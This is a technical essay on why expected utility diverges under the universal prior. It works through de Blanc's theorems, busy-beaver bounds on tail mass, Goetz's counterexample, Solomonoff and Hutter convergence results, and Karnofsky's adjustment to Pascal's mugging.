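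The argument works for proofs as well. Given any axiom system whose theorems are all true, a program can search for a proof that T(N) is below 2^−n for some explicit N, then print N + 1. The same contradiction follows once n is large enough. So such a system may prove that the tail mass goes to zero, but there is some positive ε for which it can't prove that T(N) is below ε for any particular N. Barmpalias recounts a closely related theorem of Gregory Chaitin, that a formal system can determine only finitely many binary digits of the probability that a random program halts.

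### The exact rate

Radó's busy beaver function is the natural yardstick for a tail like this, but his version counts the states of a Turing machine, and small changes to the machine's design change its values. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, measures programs in bits instead, so that a change of reference machine shifts n by at most a constant. He compares three functions:

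- B(n) is the largest number whose plain complexity is at most n. Plain complexity is the length of the shortest program when the machine is told where the program ends, so the program doesn't have to be self-delimiting.
- BP(n) is the largest number whose prefix complexity K is at most n.
- BP′(n) is the smallest N for which T(N) is below 2^−n.

Beyond BP(n), each number on its own has a probability below 2^−n, up to a constant factor. Beyond BP′(n), all the numbers together do. Andreev's first theorem puts the functions in order. If you ignore constant shifts in n,

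BP(n) ≤ BP′(n) ≤ B(n) ≤ BP(n + K(n)).

The first inequality is immediate. If a single number N has probability 2^−n, the tail can't drop below 2^−n until after N.

For the second, Andreev describes an algorithm that takes n and lists at most 2^n numbers, the last of which is at least BP′(n). It runs all programs in parallel and tracks the probability found so far for each number. Whenever the probability found beyond the last number on the list exceeds 2^−n, it adds a new number larger than any that a program has printed so far. At least 2^−n of probability then lies between the previous last number and the new one. The total probability is at most 1, so there are at most 2^n additions. After the final addition, the probability beyond the last number never exceeds 2^−n. The last number can be specified by its position in the list, written as a string of n bits, and the length of that string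 gives n. The last number therefore has plain complexity of at most n plus a constant.

The third inequality comes from turning a plain program into a self-delimiting one. A plain program of n bits doesn't encode its own length, so you put a self-delimiting description of n in front of it, which takes K(n) more bits.

K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, this bound is about 29 bits when n is a million. The tail mass therefore falls below 2^−1,000,000 somewhere between the largest number that a self-delimiting program of a million bits can print and the largest that one of about 1,000,029 bits can print, again ignoring constants. The second number may be vastly larger than the first, even though the program lengths are almost the same.

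This also limits how much more probable the whole tail can be than its most probable member. If that number has probability 2^−j, the tail has at most j^(1+ε) times as much, up to a constant factor, for any ε greater than zero. For large j, this factor is small compared with 2^j, so the previous section's bounds on single numbers were less crude than they might seem.

Andreev's second theorem shows that the shift can't be reduced to log₂ n. When a program can approximate a(n) from above, a shift of a(n) bits works for all n only if the sum of 2^−a(n) is finite. With a shift of log₂ n, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. With the extra 2 log₂ log₂ n, the terms become 1/(n (log₂ n)²), and their sum is finite. Large gaps occur between BP and BP′ for some values of n, and between BP′ and B for others, but never between both pairs for the same n.

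A large gap between BP and BP′ means the tail contains a lot of probability but no single number in it has much. Péter Gács proved in 1983 that such gaps occur. Andreev's version of the proof is a game between Alice, who builds a distribution, and Bob, who plays the part of m. Alice places many tiny weights on numbers beyond any that Bob has used. Once their sum is large enough, Bob has to put a large weight on a single number in that range, or she wins. She then moves further out and starts again. Each reply uses up some of Bob's total weight of 1, which runs out if the sum of 2^−a(n) is infinite.

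### Programs that are still running

The tail mass also measures how long programs can run before they halt. If we run all programs in parallel and add 2^−L to a total whenever an L-bit program halts, the total rises towards the probability that a random program halts, which Chaitin called Omega. Chaitin showed that the digits of Omega are random in the strict sense that no program can compress the first n of them by more than a constant number of bits.

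In *Random semicomputable reals revisited*, Bienvenu and Shen (2011) proved that if a program generates an increasing sequence of fractions whose limit is random in this sense, the sequence must converge very slowly. Getting within 2^−n of the limit takes at least BP′(n − c) terms, for some constant c. Andreev adds that it takes at most BP′(n + c) terms, which follows because m dominates every computable series. So, up to a constant factor, T(N) is also the chance that a random program is still running after N steps but will eventually halt. Bienvenu and Shen also asked how far apart BP and BP′ can be, which Andreev answered.

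The amounts added to the running total at each step form a computable series, and its tails are as heavy as those of m. This is consistent with the earlier result about computable distributions, because a distribution adds up to exactly 1, so the remaining amount can be computed by subtraction. Here the sum is Omega, which no program can compute, so there is no way to compute how much is still to come. Bauwens shows more generally that for any series a program can approximate from below, such as m, there is a computable series with the same sum and tails at least as large. The construction lists each increase in the approximation as a separate term when it occurs, and the delay can only make the tails larger.

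### Slower than any computable rate

All three of Andreev's functions outgrow every computable function. Shen and his coauthors prove this for B. If f is computable, a program can compute f(n) from n, so the plain complexity of f(n) is at most log₂ n plus a constant. If f(n) is larger than B(n), its complexity is greater than n, which is possible for only finitely many n.

Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, points out that if you take the logarithm of the busy beaver function any fixed number of times, the result still outgrows every computable function. He also considers the inverse, the largest number of states for which the longest halting run takes at most N steps. It equals 4 for every N from 107 to 47,176,869, then becomes 5 and stays there at least until N reaches the six-state record. The inverse grows without limit, so 1 divided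 by it goes to zero, but more slowly than any computable function that does.

The tail mass T(N) also goes to zero more slowly than any computable function g that decreases to zero, in the sense that T(N)/g(N) grows without limit. This holds even if g falls only from 1/4 to 1/5 between 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑4, because for every n, T(N) doesn't fall to 2^−n until N reaches BP′(n), and BP′ outgrows every computable function.

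## Why expected utility has no finite value

Let every outcome be a whole number, and let U be a computable, non-negative utility function with no upper limit. The expected utility under the universal prior is the sum of m(n)U(n) over all n. This sum is infinite because some very short programs just search for high-utility outcomes.

For any k, a program can work out U(0), U(1), U(2) and so on until it finds a number whose utility is at least 2^k. Call that number n_k. The search always ends, because U has no upper limit. The program consists of a fixed search routine and a description of k, which takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits, so m(n_k) is at least c/k² for some constant c. This single outcome therefore contributes

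m(n_k) · U(n_k) ≥ c · 2^k / k².

The right-hand side grows without limit as k increases. A sum of non-negative terms can't be finite if its terms have no upper bound.

A mechanism with a longer description makes c smaller, but the bound still grows without limit as k increases. If c is 2^−500, the bound passes 1 at k = 519 and roughly doubles with each further step.

### Slow-growing utilities

Under the earlier prior 1/(N(N+1)), expected utility is infinite if utility is N and finite if utility is log N. Under the universal prior, having extra lives add less and less value is not enough to make expected utility finite, because the search works for any computable utility without an upper limit, however slowly it grows.

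| Utility of N | Utility of 3↑↑↑3 | An outcome with utility 2^k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | 3↑↑↑3 | 2^k |
| log₂ N | about 1.6 times a tower of threes one level shorter | 2^(2^k) |
| How many times you can take the base-3 logarithm before reaching 1 | 7,625,597,484,987 | 3↑↑(2^k) |
| The largest j for which 3↑↑↑j is no more than N | 3 | 3↑↑↑(2^k) |

The outcomes in the last column get much larger from row to row, but each can still be specified with only a description of k and a few loops. All four expected utilities are infinite.

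With the utility in the last row, 3↑↑↑3 lives are worth only three times as much as three lives. An agent with these values can ignore the mugger's threat against 3↑↑↑3 people, since three units of utility at a probability of 2^−54 have an expected value of almost zero. But the agent's expected utility is still infinite. The mugger can also threaten 3↑↑↑(a googolplex) people instead, which takes only slightly longer to say and is worth a googolplex units of utility.

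A second proof replaces the search with the fact that m dominates every distribution a program can approximate from below. Suppose the expected utility is finite, and let d be a whole number larger than it. Then the numbers m(x)U(x)/d add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below, so m(x)U(x)/d ≤ C · m(x) for some constant C. Dividing by m(x) gives U(x) ≤ Cd for every x, so U is bounded. This proof covers more utilities than the search does, because the program only has to approximate U from below, without a bound on the error. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) uses the same argument on a related sum.

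### De Blanc's theorem of 2007

Both proofs rely on special properties of m. De Blanc's theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* covers a much wider class of priors and applies to an agent that chooses among actions and has some data about the world.

In his model, an environment is a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent acts by feeding in a number, and the utility depends on the number that comes back. It has already tried finitely many inputs and knows the results. Its hypotheses include every computable function that matches those results and gives an answer for every input. The expected utility of an untried input k is

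EU(k) = Σ p(f) · U(f(k)),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses f and p(f) is the probability of f.

The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that the hypotheses' probabilities have a computable floor. If all the programs that take a whole number as input are numbered, this floor is a computable function ρ such that, whenever program n is one of the hypotheses, ρ(n) is positive and no greater than the probability of that hypothesis. The second condition is that, in absolute value, U is at least as large as some computable function V that has no upper limit.

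The proof starts with a variant of the busy beaver function. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the programs numbered 0 to x gives on input k, ignoring programs that don't halt on k. B exceeds any computable function f infinitely often. If it did so only finitely often, adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. But by Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program that outputs F(s) on every input, where s is the program's own number. Then B(s) ≥ F(s), which contradicts F being larger than B everywhere.

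Next, de Blanc turns each program n into an environment, computed by a program G(n). On inputs the agent has already tried, G(n) returns the known results. On any other input, it runs program n on k until it gets an output a, then returns the first number y for which the absolute value of V(y) is at least a. If program n halts on k, then G(n) halts on every input and agrees with the agent's data, so it is one of the hypotheses.

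The last step compares how fast the utilities grow with how fast the probabilities shrink. Let q(j) be the largest value of 1/ρ(G(i)) for i up to j, rounded up. The function q is computable, so B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, let u be the program among the first j that outputs B(j). The environment G(u) has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(j), so its term in the sum has an absolute value of at least 1.

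This happens for infinitely many environments, because B(j) grows without limit while the utility of any one environment is fixed. A series can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, so this one doesn't converge. A bounded utility always gives a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

The published proof has a small gap. It treats every G(n) as one of the hypotheses, but if program n never returns a value on k, G(n) never returns one on new inputs, and the floor might then be zero. Using only programs with a positive floor to calculate q closes the gap. This excludes none of the programs the proof relies on, because they all return values.

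The floor can be extremely low. The theorem would still apply to a prior that gave program number i a weight proportional to 1/(3↑↑↑i). A steeper complexity penalty therefore doesn't make expected utility finite, as long as the penalty can be computed from i.

### Infinite or undefined

The agent in the 2007 result makes one choice and receives one number. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. In each cycle, the environment's response can depend on everything the agent has done so far. The agent compares policies, which specify what to do after every possible history, and the utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions.

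No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so the condition on U has to refer to finite beginnings. De Blanc calls U computably unbounded from above if a program can find, for any target, a finite series of perceptions that starts with what the agent has already seen and guarantees at least that much utility whatever comes afterwards. For each program, he constructs an environment that runs it, takes its output as the target, and presents the agent with a series that meets the target. This environment ignores the agent's actions, so its utility is the same under every policy. Its posterior probability is at least as high as its prior probability because it reproduces the agent's observations with certainty. The earlier comparison with B therefore still holds.

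The expected utility of every policy is therefore either +∞ or undefined. It is +∞ if the positive terms add up to infinity and the negative terms to a finite amount. If both sums are infinite, it is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no value. The 2007 paper calls the expected utility undefined in every case, but when U is never negative the sum is +∞. If U is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is −∞ or undefined, and if U is computably unbounded in both directions, it is always undefined.

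If an agent counts lives saved as good and lives lost as bad, the expected utility of each policy is undefined. If it counts only deaths, each policy has an expected utility of −∞. In the original mugging, the agent at least decides to hand over the money. Here, expected utility gives it no reason to choose paying, refusing or any other policy over the rest.

Some sums have a value only once you fix the order of the terms. The LessWrong post *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives an example in which outcome n has probability 2^−n and utility (−2)^n/n. The terms are −1, 1/2, −1/3, 1/4 and so on. They add up to about −0.69 in that order, but to 0 if you take four positive terms after each negative one. *Value without Absolute Convergence* (Lauwers and Vallentyne, 2011) proposes a way to value such gambles, the best known of which is the Pasadena game. But fixing an order can't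 give de Blanc's sum a value. Infinitely many of its terms have size 1 or more, instead of shrinking to zero like the Pasadena terms, so it doesn't converge in any order.

### Goetz's counterexample

In the LessWrong post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, Phil Goetz (2011) tried to refute the earlier theorem. He set utility equal to the number the environment returns, which is computable and unbounded. His hypotheses were functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, where fᵢ never returns more than 2^i and has probability 3/4^i. These probabilities add up to 1. The ith term of the expected utility is then at most 3/2^i, so the sum is at most 3.

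The arithmetic is right, but several people replied that Goetz wasn't free to choose the list. The theorem requires the agent to consider every computable function that fits the data. Goetz answered that a counterexample may use any case the theorem covers, and that his list could be the set of functions left over after some observations. He changed his mind because the list lacked a function that agrees with f₄ on every input tried so far and returns something quite different on all other inputs. That function fits any data exactly as well as f₄ does, so no observations could remove it and leave f₄ on the list.

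The participants then discussed whether an agent might give such hypotheses a probability of zero. One participant's example was the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. If the agent could rule out all such hypotheses, Goetz's example would work. De Blanc lists using a smaller set of hypotheses as one possible solution. But a universal prior gives every program some weight, so an agent that excludes some hypotheses no longer has a universal prior. The agent also needs a rule for what to exclude. Excluding complicated hypotheses isn't enough, because many of the troublesome ones are short. They differ from other hypotheses in how long their programs run, which is the basis of time penalties.

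### Why the computable floor does the work

Giving every hypothesis a positive probability doesn't by itself make expected utility diverge. In the same discussion, a commenter called Manfred suggested dividing each outcome's probability by its utility. A version of this idea works. Number the hypotheses f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and give fᵢ a weight proportional to

2^−i / (1 + the largest size of U(fᵢ(k)) for any k up to i).

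For any action k, the ith term of the expected utility sum is at most a constant times 2^−i in size whenever i ≥ k, so the terms from the kth onwards have a finite sum. Only finitely many terms come before these, so every action has a finite expected utility, even though the utility function is unbounded and the agent gives every hypothesis a positive weight.

This prior's weights have no computable positive lower bound. A hypothesis's weight depends on its payoffs, and finding those requires running its program. But the bound has to be calculated from the program's number alone, without knowing whether the program will ever produce an output.

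If a program could list exactly the functions that fit the data and always return an answer, it could run each of them safely and compute these weights. Another reply to Goetz proves that no program can produce this list. Given such a program, we could define a function that agrees with the data and, on the nth untried input, returns one more than the nth function on the list does. This function would be computable, fit the data and always return an answer, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every function there.

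One commenter concluded that the theorem is easy to oversell, because the result is an artifact of requiring a bound on a program's probability before anyone knows whether the program is a meaningful hypothesis. This is a fair objection to the claim that any open-minded agent with an unbounded utility function is in trouble. But it doesn't apply to a universal prior, which meets this requirement by definition because it weights each program by its length, and anyone can work out that weight without running the program.

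A Poisson prior on the payoff avoids the theorem in the same way as Manfred's. The Poisson distribution is the usual model for the number of independent rare events in a given period. With a mean of 10, it gives N lives the probability

P(N) = e^−10 · 10^N / N!

Every N is possible, and the expected number of lives is 10. Even if each extra life doubled the utility, so that N lives were worth 2^N, the expected utility would be only e^10, or about 22,000. We get a prior over environments for a given action by dividing the probability of each payoff among all the environments that produce it.

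The Poisson probability of a payoff N can be computed from N, but not from the index of a program that hasn't yet output N. The largest payoff among the first j programs is a busy-beaver-like number, and its Poisson probability is less than one over that number. Such numbers exceed every computable function of j infinitely often, so no positive computable function of j can be a lower bound on these probabilities. The Poisson distribution gives 3↑↑↑3 no extra probability for having a short program.

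The post on unconditional convergence shows that if the sum converges in every order before some evidence arrives, it still does so afterwards, provided the evidence had a positive prior probability P(Y). This is because conditioning on the evidence multiplies the sum of the terms' absolute values by at most 1/P(Y). The post adds that under a convergent prior, the mugger's threat must be either very hard to carry out or very hard to make, so that its probability falls faster than the harm grows.

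The Poisson prior can give finite expectations, but it makes large outcomes far too improbable. With a mean of 10, the probability that exactly 1,000 lives are at stake is about 10^−1572. No ordinary evidence could overcome that, although real decisions do sometimes affect a thousand people. A larger mean only moves the problem to larger numbers. Whether the expectation is finite also depends on the utility function. If the utility of N is 1/P(N), which is computable, every term in the sum equals 1 and the sum is infinite. Any computable prior that leaves infinitely many payoffs possible gives an infinite expectation for some computable utility function. Under the universal prior, every unbounded computable utility function lacks a finite expectation.

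### Perceptions and worlds

De Blanc says the most questionable assumption in his later paper may be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care about how they perceive their family and friends, rather than about the family and friends themselves. LessWrong's summary article *Pascal's Mugging* warns against reading his work as a proof that unbounded utility over outcomes is inconsistent.

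One reply to Goetz questioned whether the distinction matters. Perceptions are an agent's only evidence about outcomes, so any utility function over outcomes gives each series of perceptions an expected utility, which is the average utility of the worlds that might have produced it. But this average is an expectation of an unbounded quantity, so it may be infinite before the agent has compared any policies.

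*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, a set of notes that assigns utility to worlds, gives a more direct argument. For each number m, there is a program that has all your observations so far written into it, so it fits your evidence perfectly. It then computes m↑↑↑m and simulates one long, happy human life that many times. Its length is a huge constant plus about log₂ m bits, so its weight is roughly a constant divided by m, or slightly lower with a self-delimiting code for m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, each program adds roughly a constant times m↑↑↑m divided by m to the expected utility, and the sum over all m is infinite.

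The notes assume that repeated copies of the same life all count, but suggest that this assumption isn't essential as long as a program can find worlds of provably high utility and then run one. The search must not simulate the worlds it rejects, because the people in those simulations might count too, and the notes leave this problem open. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent perceives. It requires only a way to construct valuable worlds, which counting lives provides.

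If the agent can receive only finitely many different signals in each cycle, as a camera with a fixed number of pixels would, then a utility function U that is computable on every sequence of signals must be bounded. De Blanc calls a utility computable if a program can narrow it down from above and below by reading more and more of the sequence. Each sequence therefore has a finite beginning that already puts a limit on its utility. Because there are finitely many signals, every possible sequence starts with one of finitely many such beginnings, and the largest of their limits is a bound on U.

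Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also arrive at bounded utilities in a similar way. They extend AIXI, which normally maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, to general utility functions over histories. They require these functions to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility as closely as you like. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions, continuity implies that utility is bounded. They require continuity to ensure that an optimal policy exists, not to rule out huge payoffs. For example, suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal, even though the utility never exceeds 1.

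De Blanc's condition is weaker than computability, and a utility can satisfy it even when the only signals are one and zero. Suppose the utility is the number of ones before the first zero, and an endless run of ones has a utility of 0. This utility isn't computable in his sense, because no program can confirm that the ones will never stop. But a thousand ones followed by a zero guarantee a utility of 1,000, and any other target can be guaranteed the same way. The utility is therefore computably unbounded from above, and the theorem applies.

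Discounting future rewards doesn't make expected utility finite if the rewards are unbounded. The 2009 paper's utility function can be any function of the whole sequence, including a discounted sum, although one participant in the discussion of Goetz's post suggested reading the paper as an argument for discounting over time. If the discount halves the value of each successive step, an environment can still exceed any target by giving a large enough reward at the next step. The 2007 theorem doesn't involve time. Discounting works for AIXI because its rewards have an upper limit.

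### Utilities that no program can compute

De Blanc also suggests giving up computable utilities. His example is an agent whose utility for a sequence of perceptions is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. He says this utility is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility.

That is true for the example prior in his paper, which gives the program with number i a weight proportional to 2^−i, as long as the policy is computable. Specifying i takes at most about 2 log₂ i bits, so the complexity of the perceptions is at most that plus a constant for the policy. The sum of 2^−i · 2 log₂ i is about 1.5. But this prior gives long programs far less weight than a universal prior does. If you list programs in order of length, a 52-bit program has a number of at least 4.5 × 10^15, so the example prior gives it a weight of at most about 2^−(4.5 × 10^15), while a prior based on length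 gives it about 2^−52.

The remark is false when the weights are 2^−K. The expected complexity is then the sum of 2^−K(x) · K(x), which is, apart from constants, the Shannon entropy of m (the average of −log₂ of the probability). Tadaki proved that this entropy is infinite for a universal prior.

You can also see this by counting. Fewer than half of the 2^n strings of n bits have a program shorter than n − 1 bits, so at least half have a complexity of at least n − 1. None has a complexity above n + K(n), up to a constant, because you can describe any string by giving its length and then its bits. The strings of length n therefore contribute at least a constant times

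2^n · n · 2^−(n + K(n)) = n · 2^−K(n).

Since K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant, the product n · 2^(−K(n)) is at least a positive constant divided by (log₂ n)². The sum over all n is therefore infinite. The same happens with perceptions, because for every string there is an environment that, whatever the agent does, outputs the string with an end marker and then repeats one symbol forever.

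Taking the logarithm of the complexity still leaves the sum infinite. By Tadaki's theorem, the sum of f(K(x)) · 2^−K(x) is infinite for any computable function f that grows without limit, as long as f(L) · 2^−L never increases once L is large enough.

No program can take any n and find a string with complexity at least n, because the program and n would together describe that string in about 2 log₂ n bits, which is less than n when n is large. Complexity is therefore not computably unbounded, so this utility fails the condition in de Blanc's theorem. Its expectation under the universal prior is still infinite, because there are so many very complex strings that together they get enough probability.

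Andreev's BP′(n), the point at which the tail mass drops below 2^−n, can be used to define an unbounded utility with a finite expectation. Let the utility W(N) be the number of positive integers n for which BP′(n) is less than N. Like Ord's inverse of the busy beaver function, W grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

The expected value of a utility that takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and so on is the probability that it is at least 1, plus the probability that it is at least 2, and so on. W(N) is at least n exactly when N is greater than BP′(n), and the probability of that is T(BP′(n)), which is below 2^−n. So the expected value of W is less than

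1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The utility can grow somewhat faster and still have a finite expected value. The expected value of b to the power W is finite if b is less than 2, and for b = 1.5 it is below 2.

At b = 2 the expectation becomes infinite. The utility 2^W(N) is at least half of 1/T(N − 1), where T(N − 1) is the probability of getting N or more. We can divide the whole numbers into consecutive blocks so that T falls by at least half across each one. If p is the probability of getting a number in a given block or beyond it, the outcomes in that block have a total probability of at least p/2, and each has a utility of at least 1/(2p). Each block therefore adds at least 1/4 to the expectation, and there are infinitely many blocks.

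W doesn't describe what anyone values. On Tromp's machine the tail mass beyond 3↑↑↑3 is at least 2^−51, so W(3↑↑↑3) is at most 50, and saving 3↑↑↑3 people would be worth at most 50 units. The agent also couldn't calculate the utilities. Running more programs can only lower its estimate of W(N), because each new large output increases the known tail mass. An axiom system whose theorems are all true can't prove arbitrarily small upper bounds on the tail mass, so there is some level L for which it can't prove W(N) > L for any N. An agent reasoning from those axioms could never identify an outcome worth more than L, even though infinitely many exist.

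## Whether evidence or cancellation makes the effect harmless

De Blanc's theorems already allow for any finite amount of data, so evidence can't make expected utility finite. That includes an adult's long record of ordinary experience, in which nothing worth 3↑↑↑3 lives has ever turned up. The theorems don't give a figure for how much probability the troublesome hypotheses, such as the mugger's story, keep after such a record, but a simple construction does.

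Suppose the record so far is n bits long, and we put the same prefix in front of every program that reproduces it. The prefix makes the machine run the program that follows until it has printed n bits, then drop it and deliver a payoff of size N. The prefix needs K(n) bits to specify when to switch, K(N) bits to specify the payoff, and a fixed number of bits, c, to describe the switch and the mechanism.

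The new programs reproduce the record too. The prefix lowers the weight of every original program by the same factor, so the new programs hold at least that fraction of the total weight of everything that fits the record:

P(a payoff of N comes next | the record) ≥ 2^−(K(n) + K(N) + c).

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses programs of this kind to show that a universal predictor always gives some probability to a break in the pattern. His lower bound on that probability depends on the length of the record, but not on its contents. *Pascal's Muggle* puts the flow of data from the eyes at about a megabit per second. Over eighty years that comes to 2.5 × 10^15 bits, and specifying a number of that size takes at most about 63 bits, ignoring a constant. So a lifetime in which nothing strange happens lowers the bound by only about 63 bits. Each uneventful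 moment rules out the programs due to switch at that moment, but others are due to switch at the next.

Background knowledge doesn't make the effect harmless either. Hutter suggests putting everything we already know on an extra input tape, which makes predictions depend less on the reference machine. But a program can ignore the extra tape, so knowledge lengthens a description by at most a constant, and 3↑↑↑3 still has a short description however much physics we know.

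### What Solomonoff's convergence theorem bounds

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a universal predictor, M, learns any computable pattern. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states the theorem for sequences of zeros and ones generated by a computable distribution μ. The error at each step is the difference between the probability M gives to a zero and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors, over the whole infinite future, is at most K(μ) times half the natural logarithm of 2, plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ. If that length is a thousand bits, the expected sum is at most about 347 plus the constant. Because the bound is finite, the errors shrink to zero.

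An error of 2^−100 adds only 2^−200 to this sum. But overestimating by 2^−100 the probability that refusing to pay will kill 3↑↑↑3 people adds 2^−100 times 3↑↑↑3 to the expected number of deaths from refusing. *Pascal's Muggle* explains that a hypothesis with a tiny weight can change a prediction only by a tiny amount, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. Utilities have no upper limit, so the same hypothesis can change an expected utility by a huge amount.

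Hutter also bounds how much an agent loses by acting on universal predictions, but he assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1. If an agent that knew μ would lose nothing, one that predicts with a universal mixture loses at most 2 ln 2 times K(μ) in total, or about 1,386 for a thousand-bit μ. If a single mistake can kill 3↑↑↑3 people, rescaling the losses raises the bound to 1,386 times 3↑↑↑3 deaths, and if losses have no maximum, there is no bound.

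The theorems also cover only the observations the agent actually receives. To choose between paying and refusing, the agent has to predict the results of both, but it will see the results of only one.

### Pattern breaks at simple times

The clearest example is a sequence that has so far consisted of n ones. You could think of each one as a sunrise. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the sequence as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that a zero comes next. Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at one in 1,826,215. For the universal predictor, Hutter proves that

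M(0 | n ones) = 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

The lower bound comes from the prefix construction. For the upper bound, the probabilities that the first zero comes right after n ones add up to at most 1 over all n, and a program can approximate them from below, so m dominates them. Dividing by the probability of n ones changes the bound only by a constant factor, because "print ones forever" is a short program.

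For most n, 2^−K(n) is no more than about 1/n, so after n ones the universal predictor M gives a zero roughly the same probability as Laplace's rule does, or a lower one. But the probability jumps when n has a short description. Hutter remarks that M gives doom a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a typical day around that time. After 3↑↑↑3 ones, Laplace's rule gives a zero a probability of about one in 3↑↑↑3, while M on Tromp's machine gives it at least 2^−54, up to the constant factor.

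Hutter finds this odd but "not completely absurd". He notes that programmers expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, early embryos grow by doubling, and the petals of some flowers come in Fibonacci numbers. He adds that the probability of a zero, summed over all n, is finite, so the jumps can't be both large and frequent. He also notes that we often don't know when a sequence began, and that averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the jumps.

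The amount of smoothing depends on how uncertain the starting point is. Averaging over W equally likely starting points divides an isolated jump by about W. If W is a trillion, the jump at 3↑↑↑3 shrinks by a factor of about 2^40 but is still at least about 2^−94. To flatten it completely, we would have to be uncertain about the starting point by something like 3↑↑↑3 steps.

After n ones, the chance that a zero ever appears is the sum of the chances at n and every later step. Up to a constant factor, this is again the tail mass beyond n. A universal predictor approaches certainty that no zero will ever appear, but more slowly than any computable rate.

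Hutter's upper bound is much weaker for complicated records, though the lower bound is as good as before. If the shortest program for the record has a thousand bits, the upper bound is 2^2000 times the lower one.

### When a stranger names the number

A stranger's words are also data, and they shorten the description his story needs. Before he speaks, a hypothesis in which 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake has to include that number. Once he has said it, a program can copy the number from the data. The hypothesis "whatever number he just named is really at stake" has the same length no matter which number he names.

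We can write this as a calculation with Bayes' rule. We count the stranger as honest if he has the power he claims and names the true number of lives at stake.

1. Some honest worlds come from the earlier world program with a blank for the number. The stranger in such a world names whatever number fills the blank. So the probability that he is honest and names N is at least a · m(N), where a is a constant that reflects the mechanism cost.
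2. The total probability of hearing N, from honest and dishonest strangers together, is at most b · m(N) for some constant b. A program can approximate this total from below by running every hypothesis and adding up the weights of those in which he names N, and m dominates anything of that kind.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives

P(honest | he names N) ≥ a/b.

Both constants depend on the agent's earlier evidence but not on N. The expected number of lives at stake is therefore at least N times a/b, which grows in proportion to the number the stranger names.

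A natural reply is that liars prefer large numbers. A liar can always add another arrow to make the number larger, while an honest stranger can only name the number that is really at stake. Several commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* made similar points, and one said the incentive to lie was too obvious for us to assume people tell the truth.

The reply is right that hearing the number lowers the odds that the stranger is honest, but it lowers them too little to offset the stakes. Suppose every liar names exactly 3↑↑↑3, while honest strangers name it with probability 2^−54. Hearing the number then lowers the odds of honesty by a factor of 2^54. The factor can't be any larger, because liars can't name the number with a probability above 1. To offset the stakes, liars would have to name it about 3↑↑↑3 times as often as honest strangers do.

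They also can't do this for every number at once. If a program of s bits describes how liars choose their numbers, the probability that they name N is at most about 2^s times the probability m gives it. The rule "always name 3↑↑↑3" gives that number 2^54 times the probability m does, because the rule takes about 54 bits to state. Another commenter noted that even if the chance of honesty were as low as one over the square root of 3↑↑↑3, the expected number of deaths would be the square root of 3↑↑↑3, which is still unimaginably large.

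### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the mistake is taking the stranger's number at face value. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) uses the example of BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site that treats each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. One five-star review raises a new beer's rating only to about 3.78, while a hundred raise it to about 4.88. Similarly, a rough estimate should change our prior expectation only a little.

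Karnofsky applies this to the mugging with a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. Life experience gives you a prior for the value of an action, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value of paying at X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule weights each mean by one over its variance, so the prior gets weight 1 and the estimate gets weight 1/X². The adjusted value is

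(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1).

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, about 0.01 when X is 100, and just under 1/(3↑↑↑3) when X is 3↑↑↑3. Larger threats therefore deserve less attention, which matches Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to one person should carry more weight than a threat to a hundred.

The algebra is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the prior. An estimate of X with an error of X is only about 1.65 times as likely if the true value is X as it is if the true value is 0, so the agent ends up believing roughly what it believed before. With a normal prior, the agent already gave a value of X a probability of about e^(−X²/2), and X times that probability is almost zero. With a universal prior over whole numbers, the same estimate leaves 3↑↑↑3 with a probability of at least 2^−54, so the adjusted value is at least 3↑↑↑3 times 2^−54.

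According to the post, the analysis also extends to log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. But the conclusion then depends heavily on the size of the error in the estimate. If the prior and the estimate both have a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, the adjusted value is about 1.3 times the square root of X, which is still enormous when X is 3↑↑↑3. The adjusted value stays small only if the error in the logarithm also grows with X.

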